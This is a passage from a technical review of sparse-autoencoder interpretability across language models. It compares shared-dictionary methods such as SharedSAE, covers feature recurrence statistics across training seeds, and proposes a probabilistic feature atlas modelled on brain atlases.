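$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m\frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\Big).$$

In the other half, it picks one model at random and takes the $k$ features with that model's highest responses. Either way, all models use the same set $I$ for that step.

Suppose there are two models and three features, $k$ is two, and model B's responses are much larger than model A's:

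| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Total without normalization | 803 | 600 | 4 |
| Model A, divided by 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model B, divided by 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total with normalization | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Without normalization, the vote selects features 1 and 2, the two strongest in model B, and model A loses its strongest feature. With normalization, the vote selects features 1 and 3, so model A keeps both of its features and model B loses feature 2. Normalization affects only the selection, so the selected features keep their original values. Model A's code is (3, 0, 4), and model B's is (800, 0, 0).

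To compare the losses, assume that each model's full list of responses would rebuild its activation exactly, and that its decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one. As a fraction of the activation's squared length, the error under the unnormalized vote is 0.64 for model A and zero for model B, an average of 0.32. Under the normalized vote, it is zero for model A and 0.36 for model B, an average of 0.18.

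Each code must also reconstruct the other model's activation. Because the models' scales differ, the program first multiplies the code by the ratio of their response lengths, $\|z_{m'}\|/\|z_m\|$. Model A's code becomes (600, 0, 800), but the exact code for B is (800, 600, 0). The squared error is 1,040,000, or 1.04 times the squared length of B's activation. In the other direction, B's code becomes (4, 0, 0), but the exact code for A is (3, 0, 4), so the squared error is 0.68 times the squared length of A's activation.

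The full loss averages both kinds of error:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_m E(x_m,\hat x_m)+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\ne m'}E(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'})+\frac{1}{32}\mathcal L_{\rm aux}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $E(x,\hat x)=\|x-\hat x\|^2/\|x\|^2$, and $\hat x_{m\to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$ from model $m$'s code. The last term discourages permanently inactive features. In the example, the first term is 0.18 and the second is 0.86. Training can reduce the second term by making the two encoders respond in more similar proportions, so the loss directly rewards agreement between them.

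In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers tested the components by removing them one at a time. When every training step used the joint vote, Gemma's reconstruction score fell from 0.73 to 0.16 once it selected features alone. Without the rescaling, reconstruction between models failed completely.

### Results on four language models

In the main experiment, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 features, 128 of them active at a time, on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models of one to two billion parameters. The encoders and decoders contain 478 million parameters, as many as four separate SAEs of the same size would need in total, so sharing the dictionary reduces labelling work but not memory use. They also trained the earlier designs on the same data, each until it stopped improving or had completed 64 passes. The table shows the explained variance with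 features selected separately for each model, except for the crosscoder, which always takes input from all four.

| Design | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 |
| SPARC | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 | 0.613 |
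| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6 per cent of the separate SAEs' explained variance. SPARC's mean is low mostly because of Gemma; on the other three models, SPARC scores close to the Universal SAE. SPARC discards the length of each activation, and the researchers supplied the true length when scoring it, which raised its scores. With a fixed typical length instead, its mean falls to 0.490.

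Replacing the models' activations with SharedSAE's reconstructions preserved 95.7 per cent of what the activations contribute to predicting the next token, compared with 96.3 per cent for separate SAEs. But a more sensitive measure, the divergence between the original and altered predictions, was about 20 per cent higher for SharedSAE (0.330 against 0.274).

To measure agreement between the models, the researchers selected 128 features separately for each model at every position. On average, 59 of these were the same in all four models. The shared features alone gave a mean explained variance of 0.725, so they account for most of the reconstruction.

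They also correlated each feature's strength between models, counting positions where only one model used the feature as disagreement. The median correlation was 0.785 for SharedSAE, about 1.8 times the median of 0.428 for separate SAEs. The separate SAEs scored lower even though nearest-neighbour matching paired each of their features with the one it correlated with most in the other model.

SPARC had a median correlation of 0.937 with joint feature selection and zero with separate selection for each model. With separate selection, the models still shared 49 of 128 features at a typical position, though Gemma used only about 7,700 features and OLMo-2 about 31,000. A core of frequent features matched well across the models. The median was still zero because it gives every feature equal weight, and most of the dictionary consisted of rare features that did not match.

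### Labels and effects

Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe a sample of 100 features. They scored each description on four properties: clarity, responsiveness (whether the feature's activity follows the description), purity (whether the description excludes unrelated activity) and faithfulness (whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as described).

With one description per feature, only 10.6 per cent of description-model pairs reached the clarity threshold of 0.9. For separate SAEs, the figure was between 4 and 10 per cent, so the problem isn't specific to shared dictionaries. But it limits how useful reusable labels can be, because most of the labels were unclear.

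Clear descriptions carry over between models. About 17 per cent of descriptions were clear in at least one model, and their clarity averaged 0.85 across all four, including the model in which the description was clear. Over the whole sample, clarity, responsiveness and purity each had a correlation of about 0.92 between models. A feature that is easy to describe in Llama is thus usually easy to describe in Qwen, and poor descriptions are usually poor in every model.

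In a separate test, the researchers described each of 90 features four times, once from each model's top passages, and compared the descriptions only at the end. For 88 features, all four descriptions were of the same concept. The researchers had chosen most of the 90 for their wide use and high correlation between models, so this result does not apply to the dictionary as a whole. They also searched for features for more abstract concepts, and those that passed include one for positive appraisal that responds in both English and French. Most candidates failed because their strongest passages followed a related topic rather than the concept itself.

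Agreement is much weaker for what the features do. Faithfulness scores correlated between models at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the researchers chose the descriptions, and a separate score for the features' effects on the output correlated at 0.48. For 280 selected features, the researchers listed the 30 tokens that each feature promoted most in each model. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This somewhat understates the agreement because translations don't count as matches. For example, a feature for geological layers promotes "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

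They then steered each model with 12 labelled features. They added each feature's decoder direction while the model continued 16 prompts, and language models that were not told which feature was in use judged the results. At the feature's natural strength, the share of texts expressing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength it rose by 30 to 42 points, but coherence fell from around 4 out of 5 to about 2.5 in three of the models. The fourth, Gemma, produced barely coherent texts even without steering. Random features had almost no effect.

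Features for geological layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models at the higher strength. Features for month names and for years in citations never worked in any of them, so a feature can evidently detect the same thing in four models without being usable to control any of them.

### One decoder for all models

SharedSAE gives feature 500 a separate decoder direction in each model. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) instead aim to give each feature one direction shared by all models. A fixed random projection first brings each model's activations to the same width. One encoder then processes the projected activations of every model, and TopK keeps the strongest responses.

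A learned gate assigns each feature a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The share $g$ of its strength goes to a decoder common to all models, and the remaining $1-g$ goes to a private decoder for the model concerned. Their loss has four parts:

- the error of the full reconstruction;
- the error of the reconstruction from the common decoder alone, which keeps the private decoders from doing all the work;
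- a penalty when models activate different shared features, or the same ones at different strengths;
- a penalty on intermediate values of $g$, which pushes each feature towards being either common or private.

On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the common decoder alone explained 54 per cent of the variation and both decoders together explained 60 per cent, while separate SAEs explained 71 per cent. Zhu and Luo compare the 54 per cent with 41 per cent for SPARC and 20 per cent for the Universal SAE, but this comparison favours their method. Their figure measures how well a model's own code reconstructs that model's activation, while the other two measure how well one model's code reconstructs another model's activation, which is harder.

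A retrieval test gives better evidence. It used the common part of one model's reconstruction to find the same photograph in another model. This worked up to a hundred times as well as using the projected activations directly, though success rates were still low in a search of 50,000 photographs. The baseline is also easy to beat, because each model has its own random projection and the projected spaces start out unrelated.

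They test only image models and leave language models as an open question. The third part of their loss is also a problem for an atlas, because it rewards the same agreement that a user would want to measure.

### How much of the agreement comes from training

Every design here, even one that doesn't explicitly reward agreement, favours shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why for crosscoders in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and raises the sparsity penalty by 3 in each model that uses it. A feature shared by two models then improves the loss by 4, and a feature exclusive to one model improves it by 2. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, training favours the shared one. In artificial data, they found signs of this competition with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 true features, but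 not with 4,096 entries for 450. They think features compete for room in real dictionaries too, because even their largest SAEs are far from covering everything a model represents.

A high correlation between models in a shared dictionary could therefore come partly from the models and partly from the training. One of SharedSAE's ablations gives an idea of how much comes from the training. In the smaller version of the experiment, removing the cross-reconstruction term lowered the median correlation under joint selection from 0.87 to 0.70. Of a feature's 50 strongest positions, the number common to all four models fell from 20 to 10. How well each model was reconstructed from its own code hardly changed.

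Ognev and colleagues found that the median correlation falls only from 0.90 to 0.785 when features are selected separately for each model, so joint selection during the measurement explains little of the correlation. On Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, the median was 0.72. They also examined 66 features that seemed specific to one model, using the encoders' raw responses without selection. For 41 of these, other models responded at the same positions. Only 24 features, fewer than one in a thousand of the whole dictionary, remained exclusive to one model.

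These replies show that the agreement is not produced by the selection rule at the time of measurement or confined to the training text. They don't remove the effect of training, because all three tests use encoders that the loss has trained to match one another. An encoder that has learned to predict the features needed to reconstruct the other models' activations will still do so when run alone, on new text and without TopK.

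The decoder directions provide somewhat more independent evidence, since the loss has no term comparing the angles between features in different models. For features that all four models use, the pattern of distances between directions correlated at 0.31 across models, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. This resemblance is real but much weaker than the agreement in activity.

SharedSAE loses less than 4 per cent of the explained variance by using a single set of features for all four models. If the models represented unrelated things, a shared set would presumably reconstruct them badly. Many different dictionaries can describe one model about equally well, as the variation between SAE seeds shows, and joint training seems to find one that suits all the models. The existence of such a dictionary suggests that the models represent related things, but not that each model's activity divides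 naturally into those features.

Two of the researchers' controls did not use joint training. A linear map fitted between two models' activations, without any dictionary, explained 61 per cent of the variation on average, so the models have a good deal in common before joint training. Matching separately trained SAEs gave a median correlation of about 0.45 between different models and 0.77 between two SAEs for the same Qwen model. The same-model result comes from a single pair of seeds, but it suggests that ordinary variation between SAEs explains only part of the mismatch between different models.

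Another useful control would be to train SharedSAE on one trained model and one with random weights. A random network's activations still depend on the input token, so some features for single words would probably agree. The amount of agreement would show how much the shared text and the loss can produce without any similarity in what the models have learned.

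## Building a probabilistic atlas of features

Matching, rotation and joint training show which features several dictionaries or models share, but not how often a feature reappears when someone trains another SAE or another model. In brain research, probabilistic atlases record how often a structure or function occurs at each location in a population.

### Frequencies in a common space

The early probabilistic atlases were mostly anatomical. Huo, Swett and colleagues (2018), in *Data-driven Probabilistic Atlases Capture Whole-brain Individual Variation*, describe the usual method, which is to register everyone's scans to one space, outline a region such as the hippocampus in each scan, and average the outlines. If a voxel falls inside the hippocampus in 60 out of 100 people, its value is 0.6.

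The same method works for functions. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) mapped language in 806 adults. Most participants read sentences and strings of invented words in the scanner, and the researchers measured how much more strongly each voxel responded to the sentences. They registered each person's map to an MNI template, marked the 10 per cent of voxels with the largest difference, and calculated the share of people for whom each voxel was marked.

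A value of 0.4 therefore means the voxel belongs to the most language-responsive tenth of the brain in 40 per cent of these people, not that it is 40 per cent devoted to language. Marking only the top 5 per cent of voxels would lower the values everywhere. The values also depend on who took part, and about 93 per cent of the participants were under 40.

Averaging hides the shape of each person's network. Lipkin and colleagues found that regions drawn from the atlas underestimate the language response compared with regions located in each person, and they advise researchers to keep mapping individuals where they can. Averaging also hides which locations go together. If two voxels both have a value of 0.5, they may belong to the network in the same half of the population or in opposite halves. Lipkin and colleagues also published the individual maps, so others can check which is the case.

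Huo and colleagues dealt with this loss by sorting people's anatomy into clusters, typically 7 to 20 per brain region, and making a probability map for each cluster. For each region of a new brain, their program picks the best-fitting cluster. The resulting atlases matched individual brains better than atlases averaged over people of similar age and sex at one site.

The largest collection is the MIDB atlas, which Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues (2024) present in *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*. It holds 53,273 maps of functional networks from more than 9,900 people. There are more maps than people partly because the researchers used several mapping methods. They compared the probability maps of two groups of about 3,000 children each, and for one network the maps correlated at 0.9996. Individual maps were much less repeatable. When the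 researchers split each of ten children's data in half and mapped the halves separately, the two maps had an average similarity of 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Adding people can make a population frequency very precise even when the individual maps are noisy, but errors that the mapping method makes in everyone will remain. The frequency measures how often the method assigns a location to a network, which may differ from how often the location actually belongs to it.

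### How often a feature recurs

The equivalent for features is the recurrence rate, the share of independently trained dictionaries that contain a close match to a given feature. Gerasimov and colleagues measured it on a large scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order and changing only the SAE seed. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, the anchor, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

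$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i,d^{(k)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the anchor feature's decoder direction, $d^{(k)}_j$ is direction $j$ in SAE $k$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The average recurrence rate was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks, one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52 per cent of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs. About 10 per cent were unstable and recurred in at most 5 per cent. The other 38 per cent fell in between.

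Unstable features often respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often respond to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their written descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

The researchers then masked features, setting their strengths to zero, to see how much stable and unstable features each contribute. They masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often and less strongly. Even so, masking unstable features barely changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions. Masking stable features harmed both much more. An atlas restricted to stable features would therefore keep most of what the SAE captures about GPT-2.

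Measuring recurrence also exposes a failure that isn't visible from the labels. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had very few stable features, but many of their features still received descriptions that scored well.

When a stable feature recurs in a new dictionary, its match seems to be the same feature rather than a neighbour that happens to lie in a nearby direction. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Pythia 70M by comparing when the matched features are active. The median correlation between a stable feature and its best match was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03.

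### How many runs are enough

A recurrence rate is an estimate from a limited number of runs. If a feature recurs in $X$ of $N$ runs and $\hat p=X/N$, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

A count of 71 out of 95 runs gives a rate of 0.75 and an interval of 0.65 to 0.82. A count of 4 out of 5 runs gives a rate of 0.80 and an interval of 0.38 to 0.96. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, gives nearly the same interval in the first case (0.66 to 0.83). In the second it gives 0.45 to 1.15, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1.

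Five runs can do little more than separate features that nearly always recur from those that almost never do. Even a feature found in all five could have a true recurrence rate as low as 0.57. An atlas should therefore store the counts, so that a reader can tell 4 of 5 from 76 of 95, which are both 0.8.

Few groups can carry out 96 runs for every layer they study, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained a classifier on six statistics, including how often a feature is active and how crowded its neighbourhood is (its average cosine with the ten nearest features in its own dictionary). Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. The figure was 61 per cent for frequency alone and 82 per cent for crowding alone. Crowded features tended to be more stable. The researchers had expected them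 to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to arrange the directions differently.

A classifier fitted on Pythia 70M worked nearly as well on Pythia 410M as one fitted on Pythia 410M itself. It worked somewhat less well on GPT-2, where the researchers first rescaled the statistics. The classifier could supply provisional rates for an atlas. However, the test left out features that recurred in some of the other runs but not all, which are the hardest to classify.

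### Why published rates disagree

Averaged over a dictionary, the recurrence rate is simply the share of its features that have a match in another dictionary. It is therefore the same kind of number as the overlaps of 42 and 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose reported, and 75 per cent looks like a contradiction. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports even lower figures, between 1.1 and 3.9 per cent. The studies differ in their hosts, their dictionaries and what they count as a match:

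| Study | Host and location | Features | What counts as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Same, in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feedforward output | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
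| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward output | About 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 and Llama models | 8 times the model's width | Unique match with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 1–4% |

The matching criterion alone can greatly change the percentage of features that count as matched. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* scores the same SAEs with and without an encoder requirement. For SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, 48 per cent of features had a close decoder match, but only 1.7 per cent also met the encoder requirement. For one group of SAEs on Pythia 70M, the drop was smaller, from about 50 to about 35 per cent. If the GPT-2 features lost a similar proportion, their 75 per cent would fall to a little over 50.

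Dictionary size also affects feature stability, but how much depends on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 hardly changed the share of stable features. For layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the same change raised the share of unstable features from 6 to 47 per cent. Stability also varies between layers of the same model. In GPT-2, 22 per cent of features were unstable at layer 4 and 3 per cent at layer 10.

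The figures of 42, 30 and 75 per cent are therefore compatible, since they come from different SAEs on different host models, scored by different criteria. Nobody has scored both sets of SAEs by both criteria, so we don't know how much each difference contributes to the gap.

One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same result for GPT-2, so requiring a unique match can't by itself explain a rate below 4 per cent. The SAEs themselves probably agree less, possibly because of differences in the amount of training or in sparsity. Among features that recurred in all or none of Lim and colleagues' other runs, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. When they allowed 256 active features instead of 64, only 3 per cent of the dictionary was stable, partly because most of it was never active.

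Gerasimov, Lim, Paulo and their colleagues all fed their SAEs the text in a fixed order. Lim and colleagues think this makes the runs easier to match, so match rates might be lower if the order varied as well.

### When an entry should be a subspace

A feature can fail to recur even when two dictionaries describe the same part of activation space. Suppose the activity related to some topic lies in a plane. One SAE has feature directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane using non-negative strengths. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so all six features would count as unstable at a threshold of 0.7.

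Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They took the unstable features of one SAE and found the main dimensions along which their decoder directions vary. Those dimensions accounted for the unstable features of another SAE nearly as well as for those of the first. They also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs.

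For such a group, the atlas could store the plane instead of the separate directions. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane, and $d$ is a new feature's direction, scaled to length one, then $\|V^\top d\|^2$ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the plane. All six features in the example would score 1.

The GPT-2 result does not yet supply usable entries. Together, the unstable features have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they fill) of roughly 450 to 500, or about 0.59 to 0.65 times the model's width of 768. That is lower than the 620 or so for stable features but far too many dimensions for one entry. An atlas-builder would have to divide the unstable features into small groups, perhaps by the tokens on which they are active, and check that each group's subspace recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some unstable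 features may have a different cause.

### Sampling SAEs, hosts and families

All the rates so far describe repeated SAEs on one host. An atlas of features across models also needs repeated hosts, and the two kinds of repetition are not interchangeable. Suppose researchers train 20 SAEs on each of five hosts and look for two features:

| SAEs containing the feature | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Host 4 | Host 5 | Total |
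|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature X | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 of 100 |
| Feature Y | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 of 100 |

Features X and Y both have an overall rate of 0.6. Feature X seems to be present in three of the five hosts, and SAEs find it every time it is present. Feature Y seems to be present in all five, but an SAE finds it only 60 per cent of the time. The overall rate does not show this difference, which matters to anyone studying what the hosts have in common.

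The total also exaggerates the evidence. Treating the 100 SAEs as independent gives feature X an interval of 0.50 to 0.69. But SAEs trained on one host share everything that is peculiar to that host, so the evidence about hosts is really 3 of 5, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.88. For samples taken in groups of $m$, the effective number of independent cases is

$$N_{\rm eff}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

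where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same group. With 100 SAEs in groups of 20, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 9.5 independent cases, and a correlation of 1, as for feature X, leaves five.

Brain researchers take the same precaution. Lipkin and colleagues had several sessions for 163 people but used only one from each. In *Bayesian brain mapping*, Derman, Da Silva Sanchez and colleagues (2026) kept only one member of each family when they estimated population averages. Language models can be related too, so a chat model and its base model should not count as two independent hosts, and neither should a model and a smaller one trained to imitate it.

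No published atlas of SAE features seems to cover host models trained from many different seeds, though suitable models exist. The PolyPythias collection contains small Pythia models retrained from different seeds, and MultiBERTs contains 25 versions of the language model BERT. The closest existing experiment, in *PhysSAE* (2026), is much smaller. *PhysSAE* trains small networks to solve physics equations, using several seeds for each equation, and then trains three SAEs on every network. It measures how well the three SAEs agree within each network, but does not combine their features into an atlas.

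This section therefore proposes a design, which assumes three model families, four independently trained hosts per family, and ten SAEs per host. The example values are invented and describe a feature that responds to percent signs.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mean decoder direction in each host, or a basis if the entry is a subspace | 11 directions |
| Spread within hosts | Length of the average of the matched directions (1 if identical) | 0.93 |
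| Spread between hosts | Median activation correlation on the same text | 0.80 |
| Recurrence by SAE seed | SAEs that contain it, in hosts where it appears | 103 of 110 |
| Recurrence by host seed | Hosts in which it appears, by family | 4 of 4, 4 of 4, 3 of 4 |
| Recurrence by family | Families in which it appears | 3 of 3 |
| Firing rate | Share of tokens on which it is active: median and range | 0.3% (0.2–0.5%) |
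| Label | Description, with its score in each host | "Percent signs", 0.91–0.97 |
| Conditions | Matching criterion, dictionary size, sparsity rule, text and its order | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 within hosts |

To find the mean direction, researchers average the matched directions and rescale the result to length one. The length before rescaling measures the spread. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of 0.89. The matching threshold limits the measured spread because it excludes any direction more than about 46 degrees from the anchor's.

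If none of a host's ten SAEs contains the feature, the Wilson interval for the feature's recurrence in that host still extends to 0.28, so the host may lack the feature or may have a version that SAEs rarely find.

The atlas should also keep the individual dictionaries and their links to the entries. Suppose one entry is a broad feature, another is a narrow feature it can split into, and each appears in half the runs. Only the individual dictionaries can show whether the two appear in the same runs or one replaces the other.

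### Steadying the instrument

A more consistent SAE method would need fewer runs per host model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the ideal method as one whose independent runs, with unlimited data, would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. If runs disagree, they can't all have found the model's true features. Even if they agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

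Pooling features from several runs is one way to increase agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and did slightly better on two of four benchmark scores and slightly worse on the other two. During the extra training, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help reconstruction.

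Pooling could also make an atlas more complete. A feature with a recurrence rate of 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of being absent from a single anchor, but only an 11 per cent chance of being absent from a pool of ten runs. Keeping only the most recurrent features would lose this advantage, so the atlas should list every feature in the pool, even if its working dictionary uses only some of them.

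Archetypal SAEs restrict the dictionary instead. Every decoder direction must be a weighted average of representative data points, usually cluster centres, with at most a small adjustment. The researchers who proposed them reported much better agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that these runs all began from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training started. They measured the effects of the shared start and the restriction separately, in an image model and a language model. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched features, where 0 means identical dictionaries.

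| Version | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The agreement comes from the shared start, and the restriction reduces agreement. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, their dictionaries converged more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the distance to the nearest feature averaged about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs, against 0.17 for ordinary ones. They tested only one set of training choices, so archetypal SAEs might do better under others. Still, a recurrence rate measured from a shared start mostly reflects that start, so an atlas-builder should track whether runs that begin far apart move closer together during training.

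An ordinary SAE encoder calculates all the feature strengths in one step, which is fast but inexact. In one TopK case, using artificial data with known features, recalculating the strengths separately for each input while holding the dictionary fixed raised their correlation with the true strengths from 0.86 to 0.95. *Beyond SAEs* therefore drops the encoder and solves a small optimization problem for every input throughout training. It also penalizes features that are active together and point in similar directions.

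Compared with the average of six SAE designs, this method increased agreement between dictionaries by 17.6 per cent and between codes by 35.9 per cent on two image models and two language models. In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered more of the true features. That supports using recurrence as evidence that a feature is real, at least where activations resemble the artificial ones. The method's drawback is the extra computation it needs for each input.

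Other proposals keep the encoder:

- In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung tie each encoder row to its decoder direction by fixing their dot product at 1, which improves agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.
- *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the features an order during training, which removes some of the freedom to arrange them differently.
- A penalty on large weights, the subject of *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, raised the strictly shared portion of active features from under 2 to about 35 per cent. In one case it also cut the number of active features from 16,384 to 1,699. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from this reduction.

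*Position* (2025) argues that careful design and training choices can already produce high consistency. But such choices can reduce accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK SAEs at a similar level of sparsity. Rates from different SAE methods are not comparable, so changing methods would require measuring every entry again.

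### Using the population to estimate an individual

A probabilistic atlas can also improve the estimate for a new individual with little data. Bayesian brain mapping, the method of Derman and colleagues, combines a person's noisy scan with the average and variation found in a population. The researchers use two scans of each person in a training group. Differences between scans of one person show the noise, and the remaining differences between people show real variation. At any one location, the basic idea is

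$$\text{estimate}=\text{measured}-\lambda(\text{measured}-\text{average}),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance}+\text{real variance}}.$$

If the noise variance is 4 and the real variance is also 4, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the estimate lies halfway between the measurement and the population average. If the real variance is 36, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the estimate stays close to the measurement. In ten people, Derman and colleagues found that estimates moved, on average, 40 to 50 per cent of the way towards the population average where a network was barely engaged, and about 10 per cent where it was clearly engaged.

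The same reasoning could help decide whether a new host has a feature. Suppose 90 per cent of hosts in the atlas have it and an SAE finds it 75 per cent of the time when it is present. If one SAE on the new host fails to find it, the probability that the host has it is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.25}{0.9\times0.25+0.1\times1}=0.69.$$

After two failures the probability is 0.36, and after three it is 0.12. One SAE's failure to find a common feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing. The calculation assumes that each SAE has an independent 75 per cent chance of finding the feature in the new host. If something about that host makes the feature hard for any SAE to find, further failures are less informative than calculated here.

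Derman and colleagues found that 25 people were enough for a stable population average, but they recommend at least 50 to 100 to estimate how much individuals vary. Panels of four or five language models are far smaller, so for now an atlas can give only a rough idea of how much models differ.

The method also pulls unusual individuals towards the norm, so Derman and colleagues advise against using averages from healthy young adults for children or elderly people. People with shorter scans end up closer to the average, which can create false differences between people. Similarly, a host with one SAE would look more typical than a host with ten, because the atlas would influence its estimates more.

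## Adding a new model and finding what is peculiar to it

Labelling an atlas is worthwhile only if people can use the labels for models released later. Attachment fits such a model to the finished atlas without changing the atlas. The fit always leaves some of the new model's activity unexplained. Researchers can look there for anything peculiar to the model, but they first have to rule out more ordinary causes.

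### Three ways to attach a model

- Linear alignment, in the style of Atlas-Alignment, fits a linear map from the new model's activations to those of one panel model. That model's encoder computes the code, and a second linear map carries the reconstruction back.
- Decoder-only attachment takes the code from panel models reading the same text, and fits a decoder that turns it into the new model's activations.
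- Encoder-decoder attachment trains both halves of an SAE for the new model, while the panel's encoders and decoders stay fixed.

Ognev and colleagues compared the three methods on SharedSAE, including their own, encoder-decoder attachment. In half of its training steps, a joint vote selects the features, as in SharedSAE's original training, but only the original models vote. In the other half, the new model selects them alone. The researchers first trained a dictionary on three of their four models and attached the fourth, leaving out each model in turn. Every attachment took less than 50 minutes on one GPU. They then attached three outside models to the full dictionary. The table gives the explained variance as a share of what a separate SAE for the same model achieves.

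| New model | Linear alignment | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (left out of the panel) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2, instruction-tuned | not tested | not tested | 1.01 |
| Hunyuan | not tested | not tested | 1.01 |

These shares seem to be measured against a separate SAE trained for only eight passes through the data. Gemma's explained variance after attachment was 0.812. If that is 0.98 of the separate SAE's score, the separate SAE scored about 0.825, which matches the eight-pass version. The fully trained version reached 0.868, which would lower Gemma's share to 94 per cent. Attachment also ran for eight passes, so the comparison is fair, but longer training might widen or narrow the gap.

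Linear alignment scores low partly because errors accumulate when mapping in both directions. It came much closer to the encoder-decoder pair when feature strengths were compared with those in the original models, with a median correlation for Gemma of 0.72 against the pair's 0.79. The table therefore overstates the disadvantage of linear alignment for someone who only wants to know which labelled features are active.

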